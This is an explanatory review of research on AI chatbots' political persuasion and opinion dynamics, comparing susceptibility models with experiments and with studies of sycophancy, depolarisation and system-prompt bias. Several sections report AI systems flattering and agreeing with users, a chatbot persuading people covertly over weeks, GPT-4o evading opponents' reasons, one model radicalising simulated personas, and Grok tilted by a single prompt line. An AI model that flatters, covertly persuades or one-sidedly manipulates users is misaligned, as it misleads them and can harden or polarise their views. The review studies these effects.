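A survey scale can also understate how far people move away from its ends. Suppose that conviction has no upper limit and that the scale compresses strong convictions into its last few points. Under one standard formula, the hyperbolic tangent, a push that moves a neutral person from 0 to -0.2 moves someone at 0.9 only to 0.85. The two people are equally persuadable, but the second looks more stubborn on the scale.

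Random variation in people's answers causes a different error. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer today will probably give a milder one tomorrow, even if nobody tries to persuade them. This is called regression to the mean. If an AI argues against everyone's existing view, this drift goes in the same direction as the AI's arguments and looks like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) used such a design in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their AI argued a randomly chosen side with people between 40 and 60 on the scale, and argued against the existing view of everyone else. They warn that the overall before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. Researchers can correct for this drift by using a control group to measure how much people with the same starting opinions change without any persuasion.

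Researchers usually test for differences by fitting a straight line through the results of all participants. People in the middle of the scale often outnumber those at the very end, so the line may reveal little about the end. A straight line also can't show the sudden drop in susceptibility that some of the models assume happens there.

Finally, many experiments include people from only part of the opinion scale. *Just the Facts* covers people who already believed a conspiracy theory, and the earlier experiment in which an AI argued for or against such theories covered people who were unsure. Neither can show how susceptibility changes from firm disbelief to firm belief.

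### A spoken conversation about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful data for estimating a susceptibility function. The researchers recruited 616 people, with quotas based on the British population, and asked them whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In one group the AI held that feminism had not gone far enough, in another that it had gone too far, and in a third it had no assigned side. The researchers instructed the AI to maintain its position "if tenable", but not to persuade. A control group only recorded a short statement of their views.

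When the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people who started at the midpoint of the scale by 0.96 points compared with the control group. The effect grew by 0.25 points for each further point of initial disagreement with the AI. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the effect was stronger among people who disagreed. This is true of the raw change, but most of the difference disappears after dividing each person's change by their initial distance from the AI's end of the scale. The next table shows what their regression predicts for people at four such distances.

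| Gap between person and AI | AI argues "not far enough": change | Share of gap | AI argues "too far": change | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 0.34 | 13% | 0.23 | 9% |
| 5 points | 0.96 | 19% | 0.38 | 8% |
| 7.5 points | 1.59 | 21% | 0.53 | 7% |
| 10 points | 2.21 | 22% | 0.68 | 7% |

The share of the gap that people covered hardly changes from the midpoint outwards. The lower figure of 13% may come from assuming that the AI's position was exactly 0, when its arguments may have implied a milder one. The fitted line predicts no movement for people who start at about 1.2. If that was the AI's effective position, everyone covered 25% of the gap.

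Regression to the mean does not explain the pattern, because the control group's opinions did not drift towards the middle. The ends of the scale do not explain it either, because the effects stayed about the same size when Frantzi and colleagues repeated the analysis without people below 2 or above 8.

This range is wide enough to test the stubborn-extremists function. Someone at 8 is at 0.6 on the scale from -1 to +1 and should have a susceptibility of 0.64. They are also 1.6 times as far from the AI's position as a neutral person is, which almost exactly offsets their lower susceptibility, so both people should move about equally far. According to the regression, the neutral person moved by 0.96 points and the person at 8 by 1.71. People well away from the middle were therefore more open than the function predicts, at least when the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough.

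When the AI argued the opposite, the estimated change also grew with the gap, but the increase could easily be due to chance. When the AI had no assigned side, opinions shifted towards "not far enough", and people who disagreed with that position moved further. This difference was not significant in a statistical model designed for scales with fixed ends.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that one side is simply more stubborn than the other. A neutral person covered 19% of the gap when the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 8% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. A susceptibility function depends only on the person's current opinion, so it gives the same value in both cases, and the difference must come from something else, such as the quality of the arguments.

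GPT-4o argued the two sides differently. Frantzi and colleagues used a second language model to check whether the AI responded to the reasons people gave for their views. When it argued "not far enough", it responded to the reasons of 83% of those who disagreed with it. When it argued "too far", it responded to the reasons of 92% of those who agreed but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. Someone who looked only at opinion ratings could mistake the effect of these evasive arguments for stubbornness in the people who disagreed.

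Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards one side because of its training, though they add that good arguments for the other side may be scarcer. They tested one model on one topic with strong social norms, so the figures may not carry over to other topics.

### Firm believers in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories offer a tougher test, because many accounts describe their believers as immune to evidence. In their 2024 experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found unusually large reductions in belief, and *Just the Facts* set out to explain them. Its participants named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI summarised the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who answered 50 or more, and their average rating was about 81.

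In the first of the two new experiments, 1,290 people talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the procedure. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did calling the conversation a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. However, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points.

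The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, included a control group that talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the standard version and by 1.4 in the control group. Regression to the mean can therefore account for only a small part of the effect. Of those who started above 50, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

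Starting belief made little difference to how far people moved. In the first experiment, belief fell even in the most convinced fifth of the sample. In the second, each additional standard deviation of starting belief (about 15 points) was associated with a 0.9-point smaller effect, a difference not distinguishable from zero.

If a firm believer and a nearly undecided person move by the same number of points, the firm believer is less susceptible, because they started further from the AI's position at 0 and closed a smaller share of the gap. By that estimate, the AI moved someone who started at 55 by about 15 points, or 27% of the gap, and someone who started at 95 by about 12 points, or 13%. The firm believer was therefore about half as susceptible.

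Firm believers were still far more open than the models' stubborn extremists. The function for stubborn extremists predicts that a person at 95 moves only a third as far as a person at 55. The function for stubborn positives, with +1 standing for full belief, predicts that they would move only a fifth as far. The data suggest that firm believers moved about half as far, even at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval.

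Costello, Pennycook and Rand also asked people how important the theory was to their beliefs or understanding of the world. In the second experiment, the AI reduced belief by 9.8 points among people who considered the theory very or extremely important and by 14.7 among the rest, both compared with the control group. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. In the first experiment, belief fell by 8.0 points among the 320 people who considered the theory this important and talked with an AI that could use facts. Importance may reduce the effect by about a third, but most of the effect remains.

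Results were similar for other signs of commitment. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the AI still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation. Belief fell about as much among people who had already heard many counterarguments as among others. It fell somewhat less among those who had found earlier counterarguments weak, perhaps because they are harder to persuade or because the AI had fewer good arguments against their particular theory.

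Trust in AI had a clearer effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined the second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Belief fell by 2.1 points more for each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale. The AI still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. In the models, trust is part of the influence weight, not susceptibility. The experiments did not show whether firm believers would trust an AI built by their political opponents.

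This evidence is a limited guide to political opinions because the ratings measure how sure people are that a factual claim is true, and facts were what made the AI persuasive. A position on abortion or immigration depends partly on values, which facts can't refute. The AI also argued only against the theories, so the results show how easily it can move people away from an extreme, but not further towards one.

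### Supporters and opponents of a basic income

Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment in which a chatbot argued against each person's earlier view on universal basic income, either covertly over eight weeks or overtly in one conversation. They averaged each person's ratings from before the experiment, which reduces regression to the mean compared with using a single rating, and compared the results with a control group.

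The covert effect did not detectably vary with how far a person's view was from the midpoint, but the measurement is too imprecise to support any conclusion about whether people with extreme views are more or less open than others. The average effect was 0.034 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with an effect at the ends of the scale anywhere from zero to about twice that size.

The overt conversation had a much larger effect, which makes differences easier to see. The effect shrank by 0.078 standard deviations for each point of distance from the midpoint of the five-point scale. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when Velez and colleagues excluded neutral participants, about 7% of the sample.

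This modest decline becomes steeper when each shift is divided by the gap between the person's opinion and the position the AI argued for. If the average participant was one point from the midpoint, halfway to the end, the conversation would have moved a neutral person by about 0.44 standard deviations and a person at the end by about 0.28. These are shifts of 0.30 and 0.19 on the scale from -1 to +1. The neutral person would have covered 30% of a gap of 1, while the person at the end would have covered just under 10% of a gap of 2, because the AI argued for the opposite end.

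People at the ends of the opinion scale appear to have been about a third as susceptible as neutral people, or half as susceptible if the true effect was the same at every distance. Both figures suggest a milder form of stubborn extremism, but they depend on a straight line whose slope is uncertain.

Supporters and opponents differed more. The overt conversation moved supporters of a basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. This looks like the stubborn-positives function if +1 stands for opposition to the policy. But supporters heard arguments against the policy, while opponents heard arguments for it. The arguments against it may have been better, as in the feminism experiment, where the side the AI took made a large difference even to neutral people.

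The covert results show the reverse, with opponents shifting by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022. Velez and colleagues link this to how often the chatbot raised the topic. The policy came up in an average of 3.0 conversations with each person the chatbot was meant to turn in favour of a basic income, compared with 1.8 for each person it was meant to turn against it. The chatbot also tended to concede the policy's benefits before criticising it. They conclude that supporters were not harder to persuade, which seems right, but neither comparison can show that one side is more susceptible than the other.

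### Do people with extreme views dig in?

A stronger claim is that an AI's arguments make people with extreme views more extreme, moving them away from the position the AI argues for. Psychologists call this a backfire effect. None of the three susceptibility functions allows it, because susceptibility is never negative.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a backfire effect among 336 Americans. Participants rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), before and after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for less spending, argued for more, or stayed neutral. From reading the conversations, Wise and colleagues conclude that people with moderate views were more open to the chatbots and that people with more extreme views could become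 entrenched.

There is little evidence for this reading. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot that argued for less spending, 12 ended up wanting more. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Wise and colleagues also write in one place that eight of the 12 had chosen a lower spending preference, which contradicts the count.

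Among liberals who talked with the chatbot that argued for more spending, Wise and colleagues count 32 of 62 as cases of backfire. But their table shows that 32 people in this group (52%) did not change their rating at all. Only seven (11%) lowered it, compared with 13% of the liberals who talked with the neutral chatbot. One person counted as a case of backfire told the chatbot that it was totally wrong, then reported that their choice "hasn't changed at all", which means they resisted the argument but did not become more extreme.

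The next table shows how many more people moved in each chatbot's direction than moved that way after talking with the neutral one.

| Participants | Chatbot argued for less spending | Chatbot argued for more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 6 percentage points | 23 percentage points |
| Moderates | 34 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Liberals | 22 percentage points | 24 percentage points |

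Moderates were the most responsive group in one case and the least responsive in the other. Each figure for moderates rests on about 40 people, so much of this variation may be noise. The groups are also based on how participants described their general politics, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, not on how extreme their views on defence were, so a slightly liberal person who wanted to abolish the army would be grouped with other liberals.

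The rating scale adds to the difficulty. Of the 62 liberals who talked with the chatbot that argued for more spending, 46 started at 3 or below, and anyone already at 1 could not go lower. This could hide some backfire, but people who kept the same rating are still not evidence of it. Also, 37% of these liberals moved towards the chatbot's position, almost three times the share that did so after a neutral conversation. Wise and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it is best read as a source of hypotheses.

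### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that the same information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their politics or prior opinions. This view conflicts with all the susceptibility functions. In a 2020 article that Velez and colleagues cite, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported 59 experiments on political advertising. The effects were small regardless of who received the message.

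Equal shifts do not mean equal susceptibility in the models' sense. Suppose one conversation with an AI that argues for +1 moves everyone by 0.1. A person at -1 then covers 5% of the gap, a neutral person 10%, a supporter at 0.5 covers 20%, and a supporter at 0.9 covers all of it. With equal influence weights, susceptibility must rise as people approach the AI's position:

f(x) = constant / (1 - x)

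This is almost the reverse of the stubborn-positives function. If the AI argued for -1, the formula's denominator would be 1 + x, and supporters would be the least susceptible. Parallel persuasion therefore does not fit any rule that depends only on a person's current opinion. It moves both camps of a polarised population equally, so the gap between them stays the same, whereas under constant susceptibility an AI arguing for +1 moves opponents further than supporters and narrows the gap.

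When an AI argues against each person's own view, parallel persuasion produces a distinctive pattern. People further from the midpoint move as far as everyone else, so they cover a smaller share of the gap between their view and the AI's position. At the ends of the scale, that share is half what it is at the midpoint. The results on conspiracy theories and basic income both come close to this pattern.

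### How well the functions fit

The next table compares someone further from the middle with someone closer to it. Each number is the share of the gap the more extreme person covers, divided by the share the less extreme person covers. A value of 1 means they are equally susceptible, and 0 means the more extreme person cannot be moved. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in how the effect changes with starting opinion, so they are somewhat too narrow.

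| Comparison | Measured | Constant susceptibility | Equal shifts | Stubborn extremists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, AI argues "not far enough": person at 8 against person at 5 | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.3) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Feminism, AI argues "too far": person at 2 against person at 5 | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.3) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Conspiracy theories: person at 95 against person at 55 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
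| Basic income, overt: person at the end against neutral person | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

No column fits every row. Constant susceptibility fits the feminism experiment well but overstates how open people near the ends are in the other two. Equal shifts are compatible with the conspiracy experiment and one of the two feminism results, but are at the edge of what the basic income data allow. The stubborn-extremists function correctly predicts that susceptibility falls towards the ends for conspiracy theories and basic income, but exaggerates the decline in both. A half-strength version, f(x) = 1 - x²/2, would do better. It predicts ratios of 0.82, 0.82, 0.60 and 0.5, all within or close to the measured ranges. Under this function, people at the ends are half as susceptible as neutral people, rather than immovable.

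Stubborn neutrals fit worst. Their function predicts that a neutral person never changes opinion, but neutral people in the feminism experiment moved in both directions. However, the function is meant for cases where the middle is an established norm, and a neutral survey answer doesn't necessarily represent one. The evidence for stubborn positives consists of differences between two sides of an issue, which may be due to the arguments rather than the people.

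All these figures are averages, but the models' most dramatic results depend on individuals, because a few people who can never be persuaded can determine where a whole population settles. If one in ten firm believers were like this, the average change among firm believers would be only a tenth smaller than if everyone were open to persuasion, and none of these experiments could detect so small a difference.

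Researchers cannot identify such people from a single conversation either. About half of the liberals in the defence study kept the same rating after hearing the case for more spending, but some of them might have changed their minds after a second conversation or a better argument. To find out who cannot be persuaded, researchers would have to argue with the same people repeatedly and recruit participants known for their commitment, such as party activists or members of extremist groups. The participants in all five studies came from online survey panels or were registered voters who had agreed to try a chatbot.

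## Do conversations with AI make views more extreme or more moderate?

Ordinary chatbots seem to bring opposing views slightly closer together or leave them where they were. The chatbots that made political views more extreme were instructed to agree with their users, and one conversation with them shifted views by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Such agreement pushes each camp of a polarised population towards its own end of the scale, so it favours two extremes rather than consensus on one.

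### How agreement can strengthen an opinion

In the averaging models, two mild supporters who talk to each other stay mild. But real people often become surer of their view when they find that others agree with them. One explanation is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view at face value and look hard for flaws in evidence against it. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same inconclusive evidence to people with opposing views, and both sides' opinions became more extreme.

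Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, added this tendency to DeGroot's model. Their opinions run from 0 to 1, so x is a person's support for one side and 1 - x their support for the other. Suppose a person gives their own opinion a weight of w, compared with a weight of 1 for everything they hear, and the average of what they hear is s. Then

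new x = (w·x + xᵇ·s) / (w + xᵇ·s + (1 - x)ᵇ·(1 - s))

The number b measures bias. If b is 0, the formula gives an ordinary weighted average. If b is larger, people give extra weight to the side they already favour.

Suppose b is 2, w is 1 and the evidence is evenly balanced, so s is 0.5. A person at 0.7 moves to (0.7 + 0.49 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.5) = 0.73, and a person at 0.3 moves to 0.27. Both have become more extreme after hearing the same evidence, as in the 1979 experiment.

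When b is above 1, people who start above a threshold that depends on s eventually reach 1, and people who start below it reach 0. For b = 2 the threshold is 1 - s. If the evidence leans 60 to 40 against a position (s = 0.4), someone who starts at 0.7 still ends up fully supporting it, because the threshold is 0.6. When b is below 1, a person in a fixed environment settles at a value between 0 and 1, wherever they start.

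### Why two camps end up at opposite ends

Dandekar and colleagues then placed two equally large camps in one network, with starting opinions equally far above and below the midpoint. Most of each person's ties are within their own camp, a pattern called homophily. Let h be the number of ties a person has within their own camp for each tie to the other. The next table shows where the camps' opinions settle if they start at 0.6 and 0.4, h is 3 and people give no separate weight to their own opinion.

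| Bias b | First camp | Second camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary averaging) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The camps meet in the middle if b is below 2/(h + 1), which is 0.5 here. If b is between that value and 1, they disagree permanently, and if it is 1 or more, they move to opposite extremes. With b = 1, the first camp is at 0.97 after six steps. Homophily alone can't drive the camps apart, because Dandekar and colleagues proved that ordinary averaging never increases disagreement between connected people, however separate the camps are.

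The same bias can bring everyone to one extreme if most people start on the same side. With b = 1, people move up whenever the average opinion they hear is above 0.5. If 80% of people start at 0.6, the rest start at 0.4, and everyone listens equally to everyone, the average is 0.56 and both groups rise to 1. If the minority mostly listens to its own members, the average it hears can be below 0.5, and it can fall to 0 instead.

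*How does public opinion become extreme?* (Ramos, Shao and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result from a different rule. In its simulations, people adopt the average opinion around them if it is on their own side and stronger than their own, but they never become more moderate because others on their side are milder. Once the share of people who start on one side passes a critical value, the whole society becomes extreme. Ramos and colleagues also found that, in surveys on many issues, the share of people with extreme views at first grows in proportion to the share of people on that side, then grows faster above about 20%. This fits their model, but most of the data compare different countries at single points in time, so they can't show that people made one another more extreme.

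### A chatbot that mirrors its user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to agree with and flatter its user. In an averaging model, a chatbot that repeats each user's own opinion has the same effect as each user giving their own opinion more weight. This delays agreement with other people but makes nobody more extreme.

In the biased model, by contrast, s always equals x when a person talks to a mirror, and any bias above zero eventually moves them to the end they already lean towards. With b = 1 and w = 1, a person at 0.7 reaches 0.95 after five steps, while a person at 0.3 falls to 0.05. A population whose members talked only to their own mirrors would end at two extremes.

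The bias can also come from the source. Dandekar and colleagues analysed a simple recommendation algorithm that suggests the book most relevant to each reader. If a reader's shelf is 70% red books and 30% blue, the algorithm suggests red books more than 70% of the time, so the shelf becomes more one-sided even if the reader has no preference between red and blue suggestions.

Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found that even a modelled user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes can spiral into a false belief. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes the loop, in which the user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. But *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that such models contain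 only one user and one chatbot, with no outside influence. Friends, colleagues and the news could interrupt the loop.

An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) supports one part of this account. Participants had to work out the rule behind some number sequences with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT model behaved no differently from one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and the ordinary model's users became more confident by 5.4 points on average. Random examples of the true rule, by contrast, included sequences that contradicted people's guesses.

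### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans were split into four groups. Three discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to validate one group's perspective and question another's, and had no special instructions for the third. The fourth, a control group, talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5, and the third compared GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

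Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to make views more extreme.

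The increase is about a quarter of the 10 points that an AI typically moves people when it argues for a position. But people who already agree have less room to move, so the figures don't show that agreeing with people is inherently less persuasive than arguing with them.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Sycophantic chatbots that supplied facts left people with more extreme views than disagreeable chatbots that also supplied them, but when neither kind supplied facts, extremity did not differ. The difference therefore seems to come more from new one-sided reasons than from simply repeating a person's view back to them, as in the mirror calculation.

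Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a different result across a much larger set of decisions. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. People first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either straight away or after talking with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The next table shows the changes in standard deviations, compared with people who had no conversation.

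| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people who leaned towards a higher choice | -0.11 | -0.01 |
| Change among people who leaned towards a lower choice | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between the two groups | -0.22 | -0.03, not distinguishable from zero |

Without a conversation, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what the user already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

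Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn useful information from the AI and allow for its usual flattery. In their data, choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and more opposing arguments. Ordinary averaging is another possible explanation, because someone strongly inclined to one side who hears arguments split 62 to 38 in its favour may be hearing a more balanced case than the one they already had in mind. This is only an analogy, since a share of arguments is not an opinion, but it would also explain why the more one-sided chatbot left choices unchanged.

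These were mostly practical decisions that didn't involve party loyalties, so the convergence may not hold for abortion or gun control. The best evidence on those subjects comes from Rathje and colleagues, who found no significant effect of the ordinary chatbot. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also became more confident in their choices after talking with the ordinary chatbot, so an AI can make people more confident without making their choices more extreme.

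Sycophantic AI can also harden people's positions in personal quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict.

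### Will chatbots become more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models. All of them supported the user's leaning more often than they opposed it, but this tendency did not increase after 2024. Participants in the experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. However, Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased. The two results are compatible if people want a chatbot that is on their side but gain nothing from more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already gives them.

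Averages over all users may hide what happens to people with extreme views. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots converged towards users' initial viewpoints in 60 to 90% of conversations, most strongly when the user had an extreme persona. By contrast, a Financial Times analysis by John Burn-Murdoch, excerpted by The Living Library, found that GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok all steered hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions, even when the chatbots had information about their politics. UnHerd (2026) called that analysis "at best, questionable". If the *AI Pandering* finding holds for real users, chatbots agree most with the people nearest the ends of the scale, so a moderating effect on average would not be very reassuring.

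### Conversations designed to reduce polarisation

Several experiments have used chatbots to bring political opponents closer together. Most of their success was in reducing dislike, not in changing positions.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers expected the largest effects when the chatbot broke the usual link between party and opinion, either by disagreeing as a supporter of the participant's own party or by agreeing as a supporter of the other. They measured affective polarisation as warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other,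 each out of 100. The next table compares the other three conditions with the one in which an own-party chatbot agreed with the participant.

| Chatbot | Change in affective polarisation | Change in satisfaction (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | -5.3 | -0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | -3.1 | -0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | -3.0 | -0.71 |

The difference in warmth averaged 47.5 at the start, and even the largest effect reduced it by only about a ninth. The last result disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly understood the chatbot's stance. Of the two unexpected pairings, opponents who agreed made people warmer towards the other party, while allies who disagreed mainly made people cooler towards their own.

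Participants' own positions became no more or less extreme in any of the three conditions than in the comparison group. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with a summary of their own view, so many probably started near the top of the scale, with little room to become more extreme. They did have room to moderate, but disagreement did not detectably moderate them. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarisation had disappeared. Every group had a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the agreeing ally made people more hostile or the other chatbots made them less hostile.

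In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue either for their own view or against it. Most exchanged arguments with an AI that took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone.

People who defended their own view to an AI that argued against it moved further towards the other side than people who defended their own view in an essay (d = 0.43, where d is the difference in standard deviations). People who played devil's advocate while the AI defended what they really believed shifted less than people who defended their own view to an AI (d = 0.20), and no more than people who argued the other side in an essay. The side the AI took seems to have mattered more than having people argue for the other side.

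Affective polarisation also fell further among people who defended their own view to the AI than among those who played devil's advocate (d = 0.21). But across all conditions, talking with an AI did not reduce it significantly more than writing an essay. Among people who argued for their own view, the AI conversation lowered support for democratic norms compared with the essay (d = 0.35). The comparisons with essays rest on very few people, so these results, including the null ones, need repeating.

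A chatbot may be able to make people warmer towards the other party without arguing for anything. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), people questioned a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. After ten minutes on environmental policy, Democrats rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 after a chat about cats and dogs or a video game. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about environmentally friendly products, and conversations of this kind corrected part of the error. The simulated Republican was less environmentally minded than real ones, but the conversations still helped because it was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses.

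In another of the study's experiments, participants chose between talking with a real opponent and spending three minutes contemplating their own death. Of those who had talked with the simulated opponent about immigration, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. The effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05 after a week.

### Language models that radicalise one another

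*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes among simulated people. Llama-3.1-8B played 3,309 personas based on American survey respondents. A second copy of the model then tried over 30 turns to radicalise each persona on either a belief the persona considered important or an unimportant one.

Both attempts made the personas' beliefs more extreme on all six measures, including affective polarisation, money pledged to the cause and willingness to go to war. Reinforcing an important belief worked better than promoting an unimportant one, and related beliefs shifted with it. This resembles biased assimilation, in which agreement strengthens existing beliefs.

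This is evidence about models only. The important beliefs included the view that retirement enhances quality of life, and the unimportant ones included the view that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Very few people would become readier for war after a chat about mountains, so the scores probably reflect how easily a small model follows the tone of a conversation. Results from other simulations differ even in direction. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work in which networks of agents polarised and work in which debating agents converged because they accepted and rejected arguments at unequal rates.

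### Which outcome each kind of conversation favours

The human experiments suggest that whether views become more extreme or more moderate depends mainly on which side the AI's facts support. The next table shows how each kind of conversation would change the views of a population with supporters above 0 and opponents below it, if the effects lasted.

| What the AI does | Supporters move | Opponents move | Outcome it favours |
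|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each person and supplies facts for their side | Towards +1 | Towards -1 | Two extremes |
| Argues against each person's view | Down | Up | The middle |
| Gives everyone the same balanced information | Towards where the information points | Towards where the information points | One shared position, usually short of an extreme |
| Argues for +1 with everyone | Towards +1 | Towards +1 | One extreme |
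| Introduces people to the other side without arguing | Little or not at all | Little or not at all | The same positions with less dislike |

Only the AI that argues for +1 with everyone makes consensus at an extreme more likely. It would resemble the sycophantic chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments when talking to supporters, and the disagreeable ones when talking to opponents. Those experiments suggest that it could move both camps towards +1, at least briefly.

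However, people in the same experiments chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones and considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. If people who disagree with an AI can switch to one that shares their view, each side hears arguments for what it already believes, and the population moves towards two extremes instead of one.

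## What would it take for AI to push a whole population one way?

To push a population to one extreme, AI would have to argue for the same side with everyone, reach most people, keep reaching them and meet little opposition. The first condition is easy to meet, because a company can make an AI system favour one side by changing one line of its instructions. The others are much harder, because few chatbot conversations are about politics, rival systems can take other positions, and a one-paragraph warning roughly halves the effect of a persuasive conversation. A political elite may also not want unanimity, because a majority is usually enough to govern.

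### One line of instructions

Companies steer chatbots partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which asks the chatbot Grok to give readers context for another user's post. X has published the instructions behind the button, including four guidelines on what makes a good answer.

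Tsirtsis and colleagues used these instructions to test whether the context leans to one side. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and ran each through Grok five times. Grok wrote three one-sentence claims each time, which gave 1,170 claims. A second language model judged whether each claim supported one side or was neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After allowing for differences between posts, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

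Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed the guidelines one at a time. Most of the tilt came from an instruction for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", which widened the difference in support by 20 points. When they removed it, the remaining tilt was too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction does not mention abortion, so someone reading the guidelines could easily have missed its effect.

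The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, and nobody measured whether the claims changed readers' opinions. Despite the tilt, Grok supported posts from both sides more often than it opposed them. Averaged over equal numbers of posts from each side, roughly 35% of the claims favoured the pro-life position and 20% the pro-choice one. Someone who reads mostly pro-choice posts would still see more support for that side than opposition to it. Such a feature would strengthen both camps, one more than the other, rather than argue for +1 with everyone.

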